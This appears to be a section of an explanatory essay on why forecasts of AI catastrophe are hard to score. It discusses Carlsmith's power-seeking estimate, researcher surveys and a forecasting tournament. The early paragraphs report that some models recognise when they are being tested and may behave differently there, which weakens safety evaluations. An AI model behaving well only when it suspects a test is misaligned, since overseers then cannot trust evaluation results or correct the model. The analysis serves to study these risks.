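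Forecasts are hard to score when people act on them and change the outcome. Weather services have this problem when they forecast deaths or damage instead of wind. With AI, a forecast can lead people to prevent the failure itself. Suppose a developer repairs every fault that has at least a 20% forecast chance of causing an accident. If the repairs work, none of those accidents will happen, and the forecasts will look badly overconfident. If the developer also cancels the release of models with high forecast risks, it will see outcomes only for the low-risk models. For minor faults, the developer can score the forecast by testing an unrepaired copy in isolation, but nobody can run that test for a catastrophe.

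Nolan (2025), in *'I think you're testing me'*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. The GPT-6.2 system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. A model that recognises a test may or may not behave differently in it, so testers can't assume that its behaviour is unaffected.

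If a model recognises 240 of 300 tests and behaves well in those regardless of how it would behave in real use, only the other 60 are informative, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1% to 5%. If it recognises all 300, there is no bound, and running more of the same tests won't provide one, though more realistic tests may. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in real conversations, and far less often than in ordinary safety tests. This evidence comes from GPT-5-series models, and a model that recognised a test without showing it would go undetected.

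### Probabilities of AI catastrophe

Published probabilities of AI catastrophe have all these problems. There is no base rate, and although AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, the systems so far have been weaker than the ones people worry about. The estimates are based on arguments, trends in AI's abilities and milder misbehaviour in existing models.

In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the argument explicit in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He multiplied six probabilities, each conditional on the ones before, to estimate the chance that AI systems seeking power would permanently disempower humanity by 2070:

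0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

The factors include a 65% chance that the necessary systems become feasible and a 40% chance that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to use. Raising each of the first five factors by just ten percentage points increases the overall estimate to 12%, and lowering each by ten reduces it to 2%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

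Other figures come from surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. One group gave a median probability of 5% that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Another group gave a median of 10% for the same outcome caused specifically by a failure to control AI. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so we can tell that the figures are inconsistent without waiting for any outcomes. They are evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously, but not that it is 5% rather than 2% or 15%.

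Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) ran a forecasting tournament, described in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, in which superforecasters and specialists spent months exchanging arguments. The median probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI specialists. The discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

Waiting until 2100 won't settle that disagreement either. If AI has caused extinction by then, nobody will be alive to score the forecasts. If it hasn't, someone who considers the two figures equally credible today should raise the probability that the lower one was better from 50% to only 50.7%.

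Bolder forecasts over shorter periods are easier to test. A person who gives a 50% chance of catastrophe within three years, and repeats the same forecast three years later, has begun to build a poor record. Forecasters can also be scored on events that would have to come first, such as the systems Carlsmith describes becoming feasible, or an AI accident causing a specified amount of damage.

The tournament included some questions of this kind. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July 2025, and both groups had underestimated the pace of progress. But the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between forecasters' accuracy on the short-range questions and their beliefs about extinction, so these scores don't show whether 0.38% or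 3% is closer to the truth.
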